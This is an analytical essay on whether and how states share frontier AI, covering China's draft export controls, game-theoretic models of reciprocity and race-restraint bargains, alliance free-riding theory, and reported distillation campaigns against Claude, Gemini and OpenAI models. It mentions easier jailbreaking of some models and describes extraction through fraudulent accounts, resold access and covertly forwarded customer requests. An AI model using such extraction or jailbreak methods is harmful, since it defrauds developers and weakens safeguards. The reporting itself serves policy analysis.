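The exemptions matter as much to poorer states. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

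Suppose a ministry in Kenya already runs a downloaded Chinese model. The draft would not affect that copy, and the ministry could still pay to use a newer model hosted in China. But if it wanted a Chinese company to install a restricted model in a Kenyan data centre, the company might need a licence or be barred from doing so. The draft would therefore restrict the arrangement that best combines a modern model with local control.

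Chinese officials present the draft export controls as routine and not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). That may be true, but it won't reassure a recipient that was counting on China as the dependable alternative. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

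If China restricted its best models, American withholding would become more effective, even without an agreement between the two governments. A recipient can't use one supplier's offer to bargain with the other when neither will sell. For now this applies to a fairly narrow set of technologies, and the final list could be looser or stricter than the draft.

Low profits could also limit how much China shares. García Herrero points out that a developer can't charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone can run, and that fierce competition is already cutting Chinese firms' profits. Some firms may eventually close their best models or fall behind. Recipients would keep the weights they had downloaded but would need another supplier for better models.

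### How close the substitutes are

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest public American models by some months. According to García Herrero, Moonshot's Kimi K3 approaches frontier quality at a fraction of Western prices. The lag matters little to a school or a tax office, which will usually take longer than that to introduce a new system.

Models that perform similarly can differ in safety. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak" than comparable Western ones, that is, their safeguards were easier to get around. A clinic might reasonably pay more for a safer model, but someone planning an attack would see weak safeguards as an advantage. For dangerous uses, these models are therefore a closer substitute for Western ones than their general performance suggests.

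The evidence on which models developing countries actually use is weaker. Chinese state media put total downloads of the country's open-source models at more than 10 billion. This shows that the models are easy to get, but downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated systems can download the same model thousands of times, while an entire ministry can use one copy on a server. The total also doesn't show how many downloads came from poorer countries, and it can't be compared with use of American models through an API. Blablová says Chinese models are spreading abroad because they are cheap and have permissive licences. That trend seems right, but it doesn't establish that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in any particular country.

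Chips are different, since American officials would have little reason to require new licences for advanced chips going to Southeast Asia and Brazil if buyers there were content with Chinese ones.

A country can also use both suppliers by running a Chinese model on American chips. The United States then has some leverage, because it can refuse to sell more chips, but the Chinese developer has almost none. American bargaining power therefore depends more on hardware than on models, except for capabilities that open-weight models have not yet matched.

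### Does rivalry make sharing urgent?

This rivalry could be a reason for the United States to share quickly, before Chinese systems become the default. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, points out that institutions such as WAICO gain influence by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks. He worries that this will normalise state control of information. If Caster is right about how influence is gained, a ministry's staff, software and rules may already fit a Chinese system if the United States waits for ideal terms.

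Unpredictable American policy strengthens this argument. Blablová thinks China could look like the steadier partner because Washington changes its rules on access to American models so quickly. A recipient that remembers the suspension of Anthropic's models may accept a slightly weaker model if it gets a copy that nobody else can switch off.

But the argument supports sharing only what China can match. Refusing to share ordinary models and applications protects little, so there is good reason to offer them on easy terms. The argument is much weaker for supplying large numbers of advanced chips, because China has few to spare and recipients can't easily get them elsewhere. The urgency also depends on lock-in, which is weaker for models that are easy to replace.

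Alternatively, rivalry may let recipients take from both sides while committing to neither. Malaysia and Brunei both joined WAICO in July 2026, and both featured in the American technology deals announced in Southeast Asia that November. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are WAICO members that also buy, or want to buy, enough American chips for Washington to worry about diversion. They break no promise by dealing with both sides, since WAICO members are free to work with others.

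It is sensible for recipients to use two suppliers. A country that does so can survive losing one, and can get better terms from each by pointing to the other. But it must train staff and maintain systems for both, which the poorest states may not be able to afford. Having a second supplier also gives no protection if both restrict the same technology.

A provider can sometimes make a recipient choose between rival suppliers. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment for access to American chips because it could not get Chinese chips of the same quality. The United States would have had much less success demanding this in return for a model that G42 could nearly match with a free download. The case for urgency is therefore strongest for models, where American leverage is already weak, while recipients are least able to avoid committing to one supplier when they need chips.

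China has the same difficulty securing commitment. It can't withdraw the weights it has published, and WAICO does not require members to turn down American offers. If a member votes against China at the United Nations, China can withhold training places or future models, but the member keeps everything it has already downloaded.

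## The sharing decision as a game

Whether sharing benefits the provider depends on what the recipient does next, which depends on how the recipient expects the provider to respond. Game theory studies such interdependent decisions. Analysts assign each player points for each outcome, then work out what a player who wants as many points as possible would do. The points here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. They help show which facts affect the decision and how much the answer changes when one of them changes.

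### A single exchange

Suppose a provider decides once whether to share a model or withhold it. If it shares, the recipient can reciprocate by giving what it promised, or exploit the provider by giving nothing back.

| Outcome | Provider gets | Recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| The provider withholds | 0 | 0 |
| The provider shares and the recipient reciprocates | 10 | 3 |
| The provider shares and the recipient exploits | −2 | 5 |

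The two columns use separate scales, so the provider's 10 can't be compared with the recipient's 3.

We can solve the game by starting from the last decision. A recipient that already has the model gets 5 by exploiting and 3 by reciprocating, so it exploits. The provider expects this and withholds the model, because it would lose 2 by sharing and nothing by withholding. Both end up with 0, although an honest exchange would have given the provider 10 and the recipient 3.

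Sharing can fail even if neither side is malicious. The recipient would gladly sign a promise it could not break, because that would raise its payoff from 0 to 3, but it has no way to bind itself. One solution is for the recipient to meet its side of the deal first, as G42 did when it removed its Huawei equipment before the American hardware arrived. But then the provider is tempted to deliver late or not at all.

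A provider is rarely certain that a recipient will exploit it. Some governments keep their word out of habit, or because their courts would make them. If the chance of reciprocity is q, the provider's expected payoff from sharing is 10q − 2(1 − q), which is positive even at a fairly low level of trust, as long as q is above one in six. If being exploited reduced the provider's payoff by 20 instead of 2, q would have to be above two in three.

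The sharing game is easier to fix than the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides are tempted to cheat, because only the recipient needs a reason to keep its word. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies the dilemma to two countries that each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AI at a normal pace or a faster, riskier one. Both countries in that game need a reason to hold back.

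### Repeated exchange

Most sharing of frontier AI goes on for years. A hosted service runs from month to month, chips go out of date, and a better model usually follows the current one. A recipient that cheats today therefore risks losing what it would have received later.

Suppose the provider shares as long as the recipient reciprocates, and stops for good the first time the recipient exploits it. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The recipient has to weigh a gain now against losses later. The discount factor δ, the value today of one point in the next round, measures how much the recipient cares about later rounds. With a δ of 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 now and a point two rounds away is worth 0.81.

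A recipient that always reciprocates gets 3 in every round:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A recipient that exploits gets 5 at once and 0 from then on. Reciprocity is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4

The numerator is what the recipient gains by cheating for one round, and the denominator is how much its payoff falls between that round and the rounds after the cut-off. If a round is a year, most governments would pass this test because they value next year's benefits at more than 40 percent of this year's, but a government that expects to fall within months might not.

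### What the recipient keeps after a cut-off

The threshold of 0.4 assumes that a cut-off leaves the recipient with nothing. That is roughly true of hosted access. It is false of open weights, or of chips that the recipient holds itself. If technology already handed over goes on yielding r points in every round after the cut-off, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − r)

| Points per round after the cut-off (r) | Discount factor needed |
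|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 or more | None is high enough |

With r at 4, the recipient would need a discount factor of 2, which is impossible. A recipient that has been cut off gets 4 a round and a loyal one gets 3, so being cut off is no punishment. Revocability matters mainly because a provider that can't withdraw what it shared has to rely on the recipient's goodwill instead of its interest in future rounds.

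Although the recipient can keep published weights permanently, they lose value as newer models appear. Suppose that what the recipient keeps is worth 4 in the first round after the cut-off and half as much in each round after that. Exploiting is then worth 5 + 4δ/(1 − δ/2), and reciprocity lasts if δ is at least two-thirds. So a provider that has given away a model can still have some leverage over the recipient, provided it keeps making better models and the recipient wants them.

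A rival supplier weakens that hold, because what the recipient has left after the cut-off includes any substitute it can download. For a model used for ordinary office work, r may already be close to 3 whatever the provider does.

### When the threat of a cut-off fails

The threat works only if the provider notices the exploitation. If the recipient can exploit the provider for two rounds before being caught, it collects the payoff of 5 twice, and the minimum discount factor that keeps it honest rises from 0.4 to 0.63. With three rounds, it rises to 0.74. A provider would notice a missed payment at once, but it may take years to discover that the recipient has broken a promise to guard a data centre.

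It also depends on the provider being willing to stop serving an exploiter. In the example the provider is willing, because serving an exploiter gives it a payoff of −2 and stopping gives it 0. If the provider's firms earned so much from the recipient that serving an exploiter gave the provider a payoff of 1, it would prefer to continue, and a recipient that knew this could exploit it indefinitely.

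A permanent cut-off is a harsh penalty, especially if the provider has misjudged what happened. Suspending the recipient for a single round can also deter cheating. If the recipient keeps nothing while it is cut off, it loses 3δ from the suspension. It gained 2 by cheating, so the suspension is enough when δ is at least two-thirds. If the provider was wrong, the two sides lose one round of trade instead of all future rounds.

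The recipient has to believe that good behaviour will keep the service running. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave customers reason to doubt this. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the new licence requirement covered only foreign users, but the company could not quickly tell them from domestic ones and switched the models off for everybody. Customers in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts, and reciprocity would not have prevented the loss.

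A recipient that expects arbitrary cut-offs should multiply its discount factor by the chance that a well-behaved recipient keeps its access. With an initial discount factor of 0.9, a recipient that keeps nothing after a cut-off will still reciprocate unless it puts the risk of an arbitrary cut-off above about 55 percent a round. If it keeps 2 points a round, the limit is about 26 percent. An unpredictable provider therefore weakens its own bargaining position most when the recipient has something to fall back on.

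Finally, cooperation depends on both countries expecting the relationship to continue. Abraham and colleagues review the standard result that cooperation breaks down if everyone knows which round is the last. The recipient will exploit in the last round, so the provider will withhold in it. That makes the round before effectively the last, and the same reasoning runs back to the start. An open-ended relationship avoids this, but a breakthrough could end it. In Abraham and colleagues' model, each round carries some chance that one of the two countries develops artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work, and the game ends there. Cooperation is easier to sustain when that chance is small. By the same reasoning, it should be harder to sustain with a recipient whose minerals or votes the provider may soon no longer need, because that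 recipient can expect the benefits to end sooner.

Repeating the game does not help in every model. In Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a single round between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage, and repetition makes the competition worse. Root models two powers that can attack each other's programmes, which is very different from a health ministry renting a model. But the finding is a reason to be careful about applying the hopeful result above to the leaders' dealings with each other.

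### Adding the worst case

Free-riding is an annoyance, but a recipient that turns the technology against the provider could do far more damage than any honest exchange would bring in. Give hostile use a loss of 500, and let its probability be h. Keep the gain of 10 from reciprocity and the loss of 2 from free-riding, and put the chance of free-riding at 0.3. Reciprocity then has the remaining probability, 0.7 − h, and the expected value of sharing is

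10(0.7 − h) − 2(0.3) − 500h = 6.4 − 510h

This is positive only if h is less than 6.4/510, or about 1.25 percent. With these numbers, even a provider that is 98 percent sure the recipient will never turn hostile should refuse to share. Changing the numbers one at a time shows how much the answer depends on each.

| Change | Hostile use must be less likely than |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25% |
| Hostile use costs 50 | 10.7% |
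| Hostile use costs 5,000 | 0.13% |
| Reciprocity brings 20 | 2.6% |
| The chance of free-riding is 0.6 | 0.55% |
| Free-riding costs 4 | 1.14% |

Doubling the loss from free-riding barely matters, but doubling its probability matters more, mainly because each free-rider is a recipient that might have brought in 10. The size of the worst case matters most because plausible guesses about it differ widely. The worst case for a model that can break into power grids might be a thousand or more times as bad as for a crop-advice tool, while few deals are a thousand times as profitable as others.

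The calculation assumes that withholding prevents the whole loss. If the recipient could do four-fifths of the damage with a rival's model, sharing adds only 100 to the expected harm, and the limit rises to 5.8 percent. If instead the provider hosts the model and can stop half of hostile uses before they do damage, the original limit rises to 2.5 percent. Both adjustments favour sharing ordinary capabilities and hosting unusual ones.

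If the provider can't take a transfer back, h is the chance of hostile use over the technology's whole useful life. If that is ten years, an h of 1.25 percent means only about 0.13 percent a year. A provider that can end access each year decides again each time, with another year's information about the recipient's government.

A positive expected value can also hide a substantial chance of a large loss. If 50 recipients each have a 1 percent chance of turning hostile, each passes the test with an expected value of 1.3, and together they are worth 65. But if the risks are independent, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one turns hostile and the provider loses 500. Some governments would accept that gamble, but one that thought it might not recover from a loss of 500 would be right to refuse, even though the expected value is positive.

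Nobody can estimate the chance of hostile use precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 2 percent, so the threshold is a poor test of whether a particular government deserves access. It works better for comparing forms of sharing with the same recipient, because the unknown probability is roughly the same for each form while the size of the possible loss differs.

### Paying a laggard not to race

So far the recipient has offered money, votes or services in return. It might instead agree not to develop the most dangerous AI itself. Only a state that could plausibly develop such AI has this to offer, so the bargain is more relevant to China, or to a group of middle powers, than to most recipients.

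Abraham and colleagues show why countries might need an incentive for such restraint. Suppose that reaching artificial general intelligence first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. If both countries go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If one goes faster, the slower one's chance drops to a quarter. Going faster therefore raises a country's expected reward by a quarter of the 80-point difference between first and second, or 20. If rushing creates a shared danger that lowers each country's expected reward by less than 20, both will rush, even though both would be better off if neither did. If the reduction is more than 20, going slowly is stable as long as each country trusts the other to do the same.

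*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, works out a bargain for this situation. It is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exchanges civilian nuclear help for a promise not to build weapons. A leader shares some of its older discoveries, and in return a laggard stops racing. The model runs over several periods and measures the gap between the two as the number of discoveries by which the leader is ahead.

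1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research may produce a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
2. Both states learn what happened. Any discovery at the frontier could turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that settles the race. Neither state knows in advance how far away it is.
3. If nobody has reached it, the state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

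Every discovery has a fixed value per period. A state that alone holds a discovery gets all of that value, and if both states hold it, they split the value equally. A leader that shares a discovery therefore gives up half of that value to the laggard, which gets it without paying for research or risking an accident, since the leader has already tested the discovery. When one state reaches transformative AI, it receives a prize in every later period and the other incurs a penalty.

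Under the deal, the leader hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. The laggard does no research. If the leader ever fails to hand over a discovery it owes, or the laggard ever does research, the deal ends permanently and the two go back to racing as they would have without it. This is the grim trigger again, except that now a breach by either side sets it off.

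### A worked example

Stafford and Trager illustrate the bargain with these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ (delta) | Discount factor | 0.95 |
| ν (nu) | Chance that a period of research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ (theta) | Chance that the next frontier discovery is transformative AI | 0.1 |
| λφ (lambda times phi) | Expected accident cost to each state, per period, from one state's research | 0.25 |
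| α (alpha) | Value of a discovery per period | 0.9 |
| τ (tau) | Winner's prize per period | 1 |
| κ (kappa) | Loser's penalty per period | 4 |

A leader doing research alone has a 4 percent chance per period of reaching transformative AI, so it would take 25 periods on average.

Whether the deal holds depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. At a gap of 1, the laggard defects because its chance of winning is good enough that it would rather race than accept second place. At a gap of 2, both states cooperate. At a gap of 3 or more, the laggard would still take the deal, but the leader defects.

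By refusing to hand over an older discovery, the leader keeps earning 0.9 a period from it instead of 0.45. But the laggard then starts racing again, and accidents reduce the leader's expected payoff by 0.25 a period for as long as the race lasts. The leader also risks coming second, which would leave it 5 a period worse off than coming first. That risk is large enough to make the leader hand over the discovery when the gap is 2, but not when it is 3.

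The leader also cannot count on the laggard giving up. A discovery that the laggard makes for itself while catching up is worth 0.45 in every later period, or about 8.6 in present value. A period of research has a 40 percent chance of producing one, so its expected benefit is about 3.4, compared with a loss of 1.25 that includes harm from the laggard's own accidents. Research is therefore worthwhile even for a laggard with no hope of winning, so breaking the deal leads to a race that lasts until one of them reaches the breakthrough.

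Stafford and Trager call this pattern the Goldilocks effect: the states can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. It appears when discoveries come often, each one is moderately valuable, the breakthrough is probably some way off and the stakes are high. Surprisingly, high stakes help because they make the leader willing to accept a deal. In Stafford and Trager's example, cutting the loser's penalty from 4 to 1 makes the laggard willing to accept the deal at every gap, but the leader refuses at every gap because it has less to fear from a race.

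A race can have high stakes without a small lead deciding everything. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study states that trade safety for speed and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead does decide everything. So a leader might have a stronger reason to make a deal when failing to make one is worst.

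The other pattern, the Hopeless Laggard effect, appears when ordinary discoveries are worth less. A laggard that is far enough behind then stays out of the race. Sometimes it stays out only because the leader shares with it. The leader will do this, however wide the gap, if the laggard's accidents would be harmful enough. Sometimes the laggard gives up and the leader shares nothing. With the other values in the example unchanged, research is no longer worthwhile for a hopeless laggard once a discovery is worth less than about 0.33 per period.

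### Why cash can fail where knowledge works

Payments alone may not keep the laggard out of the race, though they seem simpler than sharing knowledge. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and then race. Regular payments avoid that problem, but a laggard that does no research and receives no knowledge falls further behind with each of the leader's discoveries. Eventually it is too far behind to threaten anyone, and the leader has no more reason to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it plans to start racing just before then. The leader can foresee that too, and would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so the deal can fail from the start.

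Sharing knowledge keeps the gap between leader and laggard constant, so the laggard can always resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. The most original argument in *The IAEA Solution* is that this makes the promise believable, because the leader is helping to preserve the threat that enforces it.

Stafford and Trager find cases in which paying cash and sharing knowledge both work, and others in which only cash does. Sharing knowledge works better than paying cash when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. If discoveries are slow, the laggard can expect many years of payments before the gap becomes too large to close, and may well be content with that.

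Hosted access is another form of compensation, and it has the same weakness as cash. A laggard that uses the leader's model through an API gets the benefit without learning how to build one, so it keeps falling behind. In the repeated game, revocable access sustained the bargain because it protected the provider against a recipient that gave nothing back. Here the concern is cheating by the provider, because a state that gives up its own frontier programme in return for access has to trust the provider more each year.

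Patell and Guest (2026) face a similar problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they ask how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. Incentives that bind a state today may not bind it once AI has made it far stronger. Even a large deposit that the leader would forfeit for breaking its word might not bind it for long, because rapid economic growth could make the sum trivial. Intentions can also change, since new people take office and those already there may want more as more becomes possible. Patell and Guest think a promise is easier to believe if rivals are unsure that the leader will ever get so far ahead, or expect to catch up later. By the same reasoning, a laggard should be more willing to accept payment while the race still looks open.

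### Cheating in secret

In the basic model each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this for one side at a time.

If the laggard can do research in secret, it can try to overtake the leader while still receiving the leader's older discoveries. It can't openly use what it finds, because that would reveal the research, as would an accident. For some parameter values, secret research is still worthwhile, so the leader expects it and refuses to share. The laggard has too little to gain from it when the breakthrough is probably many periods away, or when accidents are likely or costly.

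If the leader can hide its discoveries, the laggard can't tell when it is owed one. The two states can instead agree that the leader will share one discovery every fixed number of periods. But an unlucky leader may have nothing left to share when a discovery is due, and the laggard can't distinguish that from cheating. The deal may then collapse even though nobody cheated. For some parameter values, both states would still agree to it.

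These results suggest that a deal can survive without perfect inspection. They do not cover the case where both sides can hide their actions, which is usual between rival powers.

### What the model leaves out

No one knows how to convert a lead in months into a gap of 1, 2 or 3. China might be too close to accept a bargain if judged by the performance of its AI models, or too far behind to be worth offering one if judged by computing power. The game therefore can't show whether a bargain is possible, but it identifies what each side would be calculating.

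The model also leaves out hostile use. Accidents in it happen only when a state does its own research, so shared knowledge is safe by assumption. A real leader would have to consider that the laggard might use that knowledge as a weapon. A rival's restraint could be worth much more to the leader than a contract. If the gain in the earlier calculation were 100 instead of 10, sharing would be worthwhile as long as the chance of hostile use was below about 11.6 percent. But a rival whose restraint is worth 100 is also more likely than most recipients to turn hostile, and better able to do harm.

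The laggard in the model can offer only restraint, but real states can offer more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a laggard could make concessions to bring a reluctant leader into an agreement. It also calculates that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might prefer an equal agreement if the race is dangerous enough. Such concessions would make the leader cooperate at wider gaps than Stafford and Trager find.

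A leader can also slow a race by pausing, without compensating anyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing AI firms. The firm that is behind always races, while the leader races until it is a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. This reverses the roles in the sharing deal, because the leader stops and the laggard continues. Faster progress in safety makes the arrangement easier to sustain, but an all-out race remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

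### States too far behind to race

Most recipients could not enter the race. The model gives every state the same research costs and the same chance of a discovery, which is far from true of a low-income country. The cost of the most advanced systems grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A leader that cares only about the race would give nothing to a country that can't afford to enter, because that country has no place in the race to give up.

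Sharing with poorer states may still be right, but the case for it has to rest on trade, diplomatic support, help with enforcement, or duty, rather than on preventing a race. A poor recipient's side of the bargain then looks much more like the simple repeated game, in which it gives something modest in every round and gets continued access.

The provider can also usefully ask for different things. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats benefit sharing as a way to draw states that are not at the frontier into international agreements. Such a state can adopt rules, accept inspections and refuse to let others use its territory to get around controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that states would join a system to control advanced chips, even if they disliked it at first, to keep receiving the chips. Because chips go out of date, the supplier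 has something new to withhold every few years, which is the condition for reciprocity to last. But the controls also encourage smuggling and domestic supply chains, which leave a country with more if it is cut off.

A state that can't race may still affect a race between others. If it has cheap electricity and a place to build, it could host data centres for the laggard and narrow the gap. The leader would then have a reason to offer it something in return for its cooperation, even though the state poses no threat by itself. This applies to the Gulf states and perhaps to Malaysia, but hardly to a small, poor country with an unreliable grid.

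Several states might also pool their resources. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this for regional groups, mainly as protection against losing access. If a group came close enough to the frontier to be a credible competitor, it could also bargain by offering to hold back, which none of its members could do alone.

If leaders pay only the states that could race, states that want to be paid have an incentive to start a frontier programme, or at least to look as though they might. A provider could weaken this incentive by offering good terms to states that never start one. Those states would not have raced anyway, but part of the purpose of paying them would be to show others that they don't need a frontier programme to get good terms.

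Sharing can also make a weak state more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a companion draft, is about states that deploy technology before they know how to make it safe. In it, a laggard with low capability leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader, so a transfer that lets it catch up might remove that restraint. When a state is far behind, this is another reason to give it finished applications or older models, along with the leader's safety methods, before giving it the means to build at the frontier.

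## How recipients can take without giving back

Americans have long accused their NATO allies of free-riding. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains why smaller allies tend to pay less than their share. The theory applies well to some kinds of AI sharing, but badly to those where the provider can charge more or refuse to share.

### Why the largest ally pays more

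In the 1960s the smaller members of NATO spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the United States did, although the European members were much closer to the likely front. Olson and Zeckhauser showed that national self-interest was enough to explain this difference, which some people attributed to American virtue or to irresponsibility elsewhere.

They treat allied defence as a public good. A good is public if the supplier can't feasibly exclude people who haven't paid, or if an extra user adds little or no cost. Once NATO was defending West Germany and France, for example, defending Belgium added almost no cost.

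The paper imagines two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose that each unit of defence costs $11 billion and protects both of them, and that Big Atlantis values every unit twice as highly. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| Unit of defence | Worth to Big Atlantis ($bn) | Worth to Little Atlantis ($bn) | Worth to both ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Second | 20 | 10 | 30 |
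| Third | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Fourth | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Fifth | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Alone, Big Atlantis would buy four units of defence and Little Atlantis would buy one. When they are allies, Big Atlantis still buys four, but Little Atlantis buys none, because a fifth unit would cost $11 billion and be worth only $4 billion to it. Big Atlantis therefore pays the full cost for two-thirds of the benefit. The allies also end up with too little defence, because a fifth unit would be worth $12 billion to them together but neither will pay for it alone.

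Real alliances are less lopsided. A country that gets free protection can afford more of everything, including defence, and armies also serve purely national purposes. In 1964 Portugal had one of the smallest economies in NATO and was fighting an independence movement in Angola. It spent 7.7 percent of its national product on defence, second only to the United States at 9 percent. Across the 14 members in Olson and Zeckhauser's data, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, which is moderate and statistically significant.

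A large ally is also in a weak bargaining position. It values the common defence most, so it would lose most by withholding its own contribution, and it has little to gain from a small ally's contribution. It can't easily threaten to leave the small ally undefended, because conquering that ally would strengthen their common enemy.

This does not make the small ally a cheat. Little Atlantis broke no promise when it declined to buy something that cost more than it was worth to it. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders*, a later article on the theory, notes that the meaning of the free-rider charge was still in doubt more than twenty years after Olson and Zeckhauser made it.

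### Where AI fits the theory

Hosted access to a model is not a public good. The provider can refuse a customer, and every request uses computing power that someone else could have used. Chips are even less like a public good, because a chip can't be in two countries at once. Olson and Zeckhauser distinguish trade in private goods from alliances, noting that such trade would be just as useful between enemies. If a recipient pays too little for chips or hosted access, the provider can raise the price or stop supplying.

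Open weights are almost a pure public good, because nobody can exclude a user once the weights are released, and another download costs the developer practically nothing. Published safety research is similar.

The theory also applies to controlling dangerous AI. Suppose an inspection office in a small recipient state would cost $5 million each year and prevent harm worth $1 million to that state, $30 million to the United States and $20 million to everyone else. The total benefit is about ten times the cost, but the recipient would lose $4 million a year if it paid for the office itself.

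A recipient might accept access and then ignore the safety rules it promised to follow. For example, it can pass the required law, receive the chips and leave the inspectors' posts empty. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this apart from a poor government struggling to fill the posts, so the threat of a cut-off, which sustains cooperation in the repeated game, may not work. There is little public evidence on how often governments break such promises, partly because most of the agreements are recent.

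Olson and Zeckhauser propose that members split the cost of each additional unit in proportion to the benefit they get from it. By that rule, the small state would pay about 2 percent of the inspection bill. The United States would still come out $25 million ahead if it paid the whole bill. A provider that complains about weak enforcement abroad may therefore do better to fund the inspectors itself than to demand that the recipient pay.

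### What an unpaid user costs

A recipient may use a model for free or at a subsidised price and give nothing else in return. This costs the provider more if the recipient would otherwise have paid.

Suppose it costs a provider $1 a month to serve a user, and the normal price is $20 a month. Each free user costs the provider that $1, plus $19 in lost profit if the user would otherwise have paid. If the chance of a sale was 2 percent, the expected loss is $1.38 a month. If it was 80 percent, the expected loss is $16.20. A company that counts every free user as $20 of lost revenue greatly overstates its losses in poor countries, where few users could have paid that much.

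The provider has no serving cost when it releases open weights, because users run the model on their own machines. If it hosts the model instead, the serving cost can be much higher than $1 when computing power is scarce.

Users who pay nothing may also give something back. Olson and Zeckhauser note that it can be worthwhile to admit new users for free, or even subsidize them, if they will help pay for a larger supply. For AI, the contribution might be test results in a language the developer knows little about, or data that users don't know they are giving. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi offered a free trial of one of its models, extended it, and replayed users' sessions through Anthropic's model Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial for this purpose.

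Free-riding does more damage when it spreads to paying customers, because revenue from the current model helps to fund the next one. A provider can afford to give free access to a million people who would never have bought the service, but perhaps not to a million who would. The loss can also be large if the free-rider builds a competing product with what it has taken.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability, without access to its weights. A developer sends the stronger model many requests in a field such as programming, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Records of the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable.

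Distillation is common and often legitimate. AI companies distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service, often through false accounts.

OpenAI began raising concerns about this privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In a memo to a US congressional committee in February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", as Taipei Times (2026) reports. Google has described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to copy its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English. It says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning.

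The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

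Later campaigns were much larger. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare. By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories, all based in China, and gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
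| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover different periods and because an exchange is not the same as a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's, which gave it data and saved it computing power. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

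The other two laboratories, SenseTime and MiniMax, took less direct routes. SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges with those models.

China's commerce ministry says the American government's charges have no basis in fact or law, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, calls Anthropic's claims about Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic has a commercial interest in accusing its competitors, and outsiders can't check its logs. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, and three American security agencies have named six Chinese companies.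 It is hard to doubt that large-scale distillation took place, but much less certain how much it helped the Chinese companies.

### How much distillers gain

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of these companies' AI development rather than just a supplement. They base this partly on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also say DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the true cost of the data DeepSeek took from other models.

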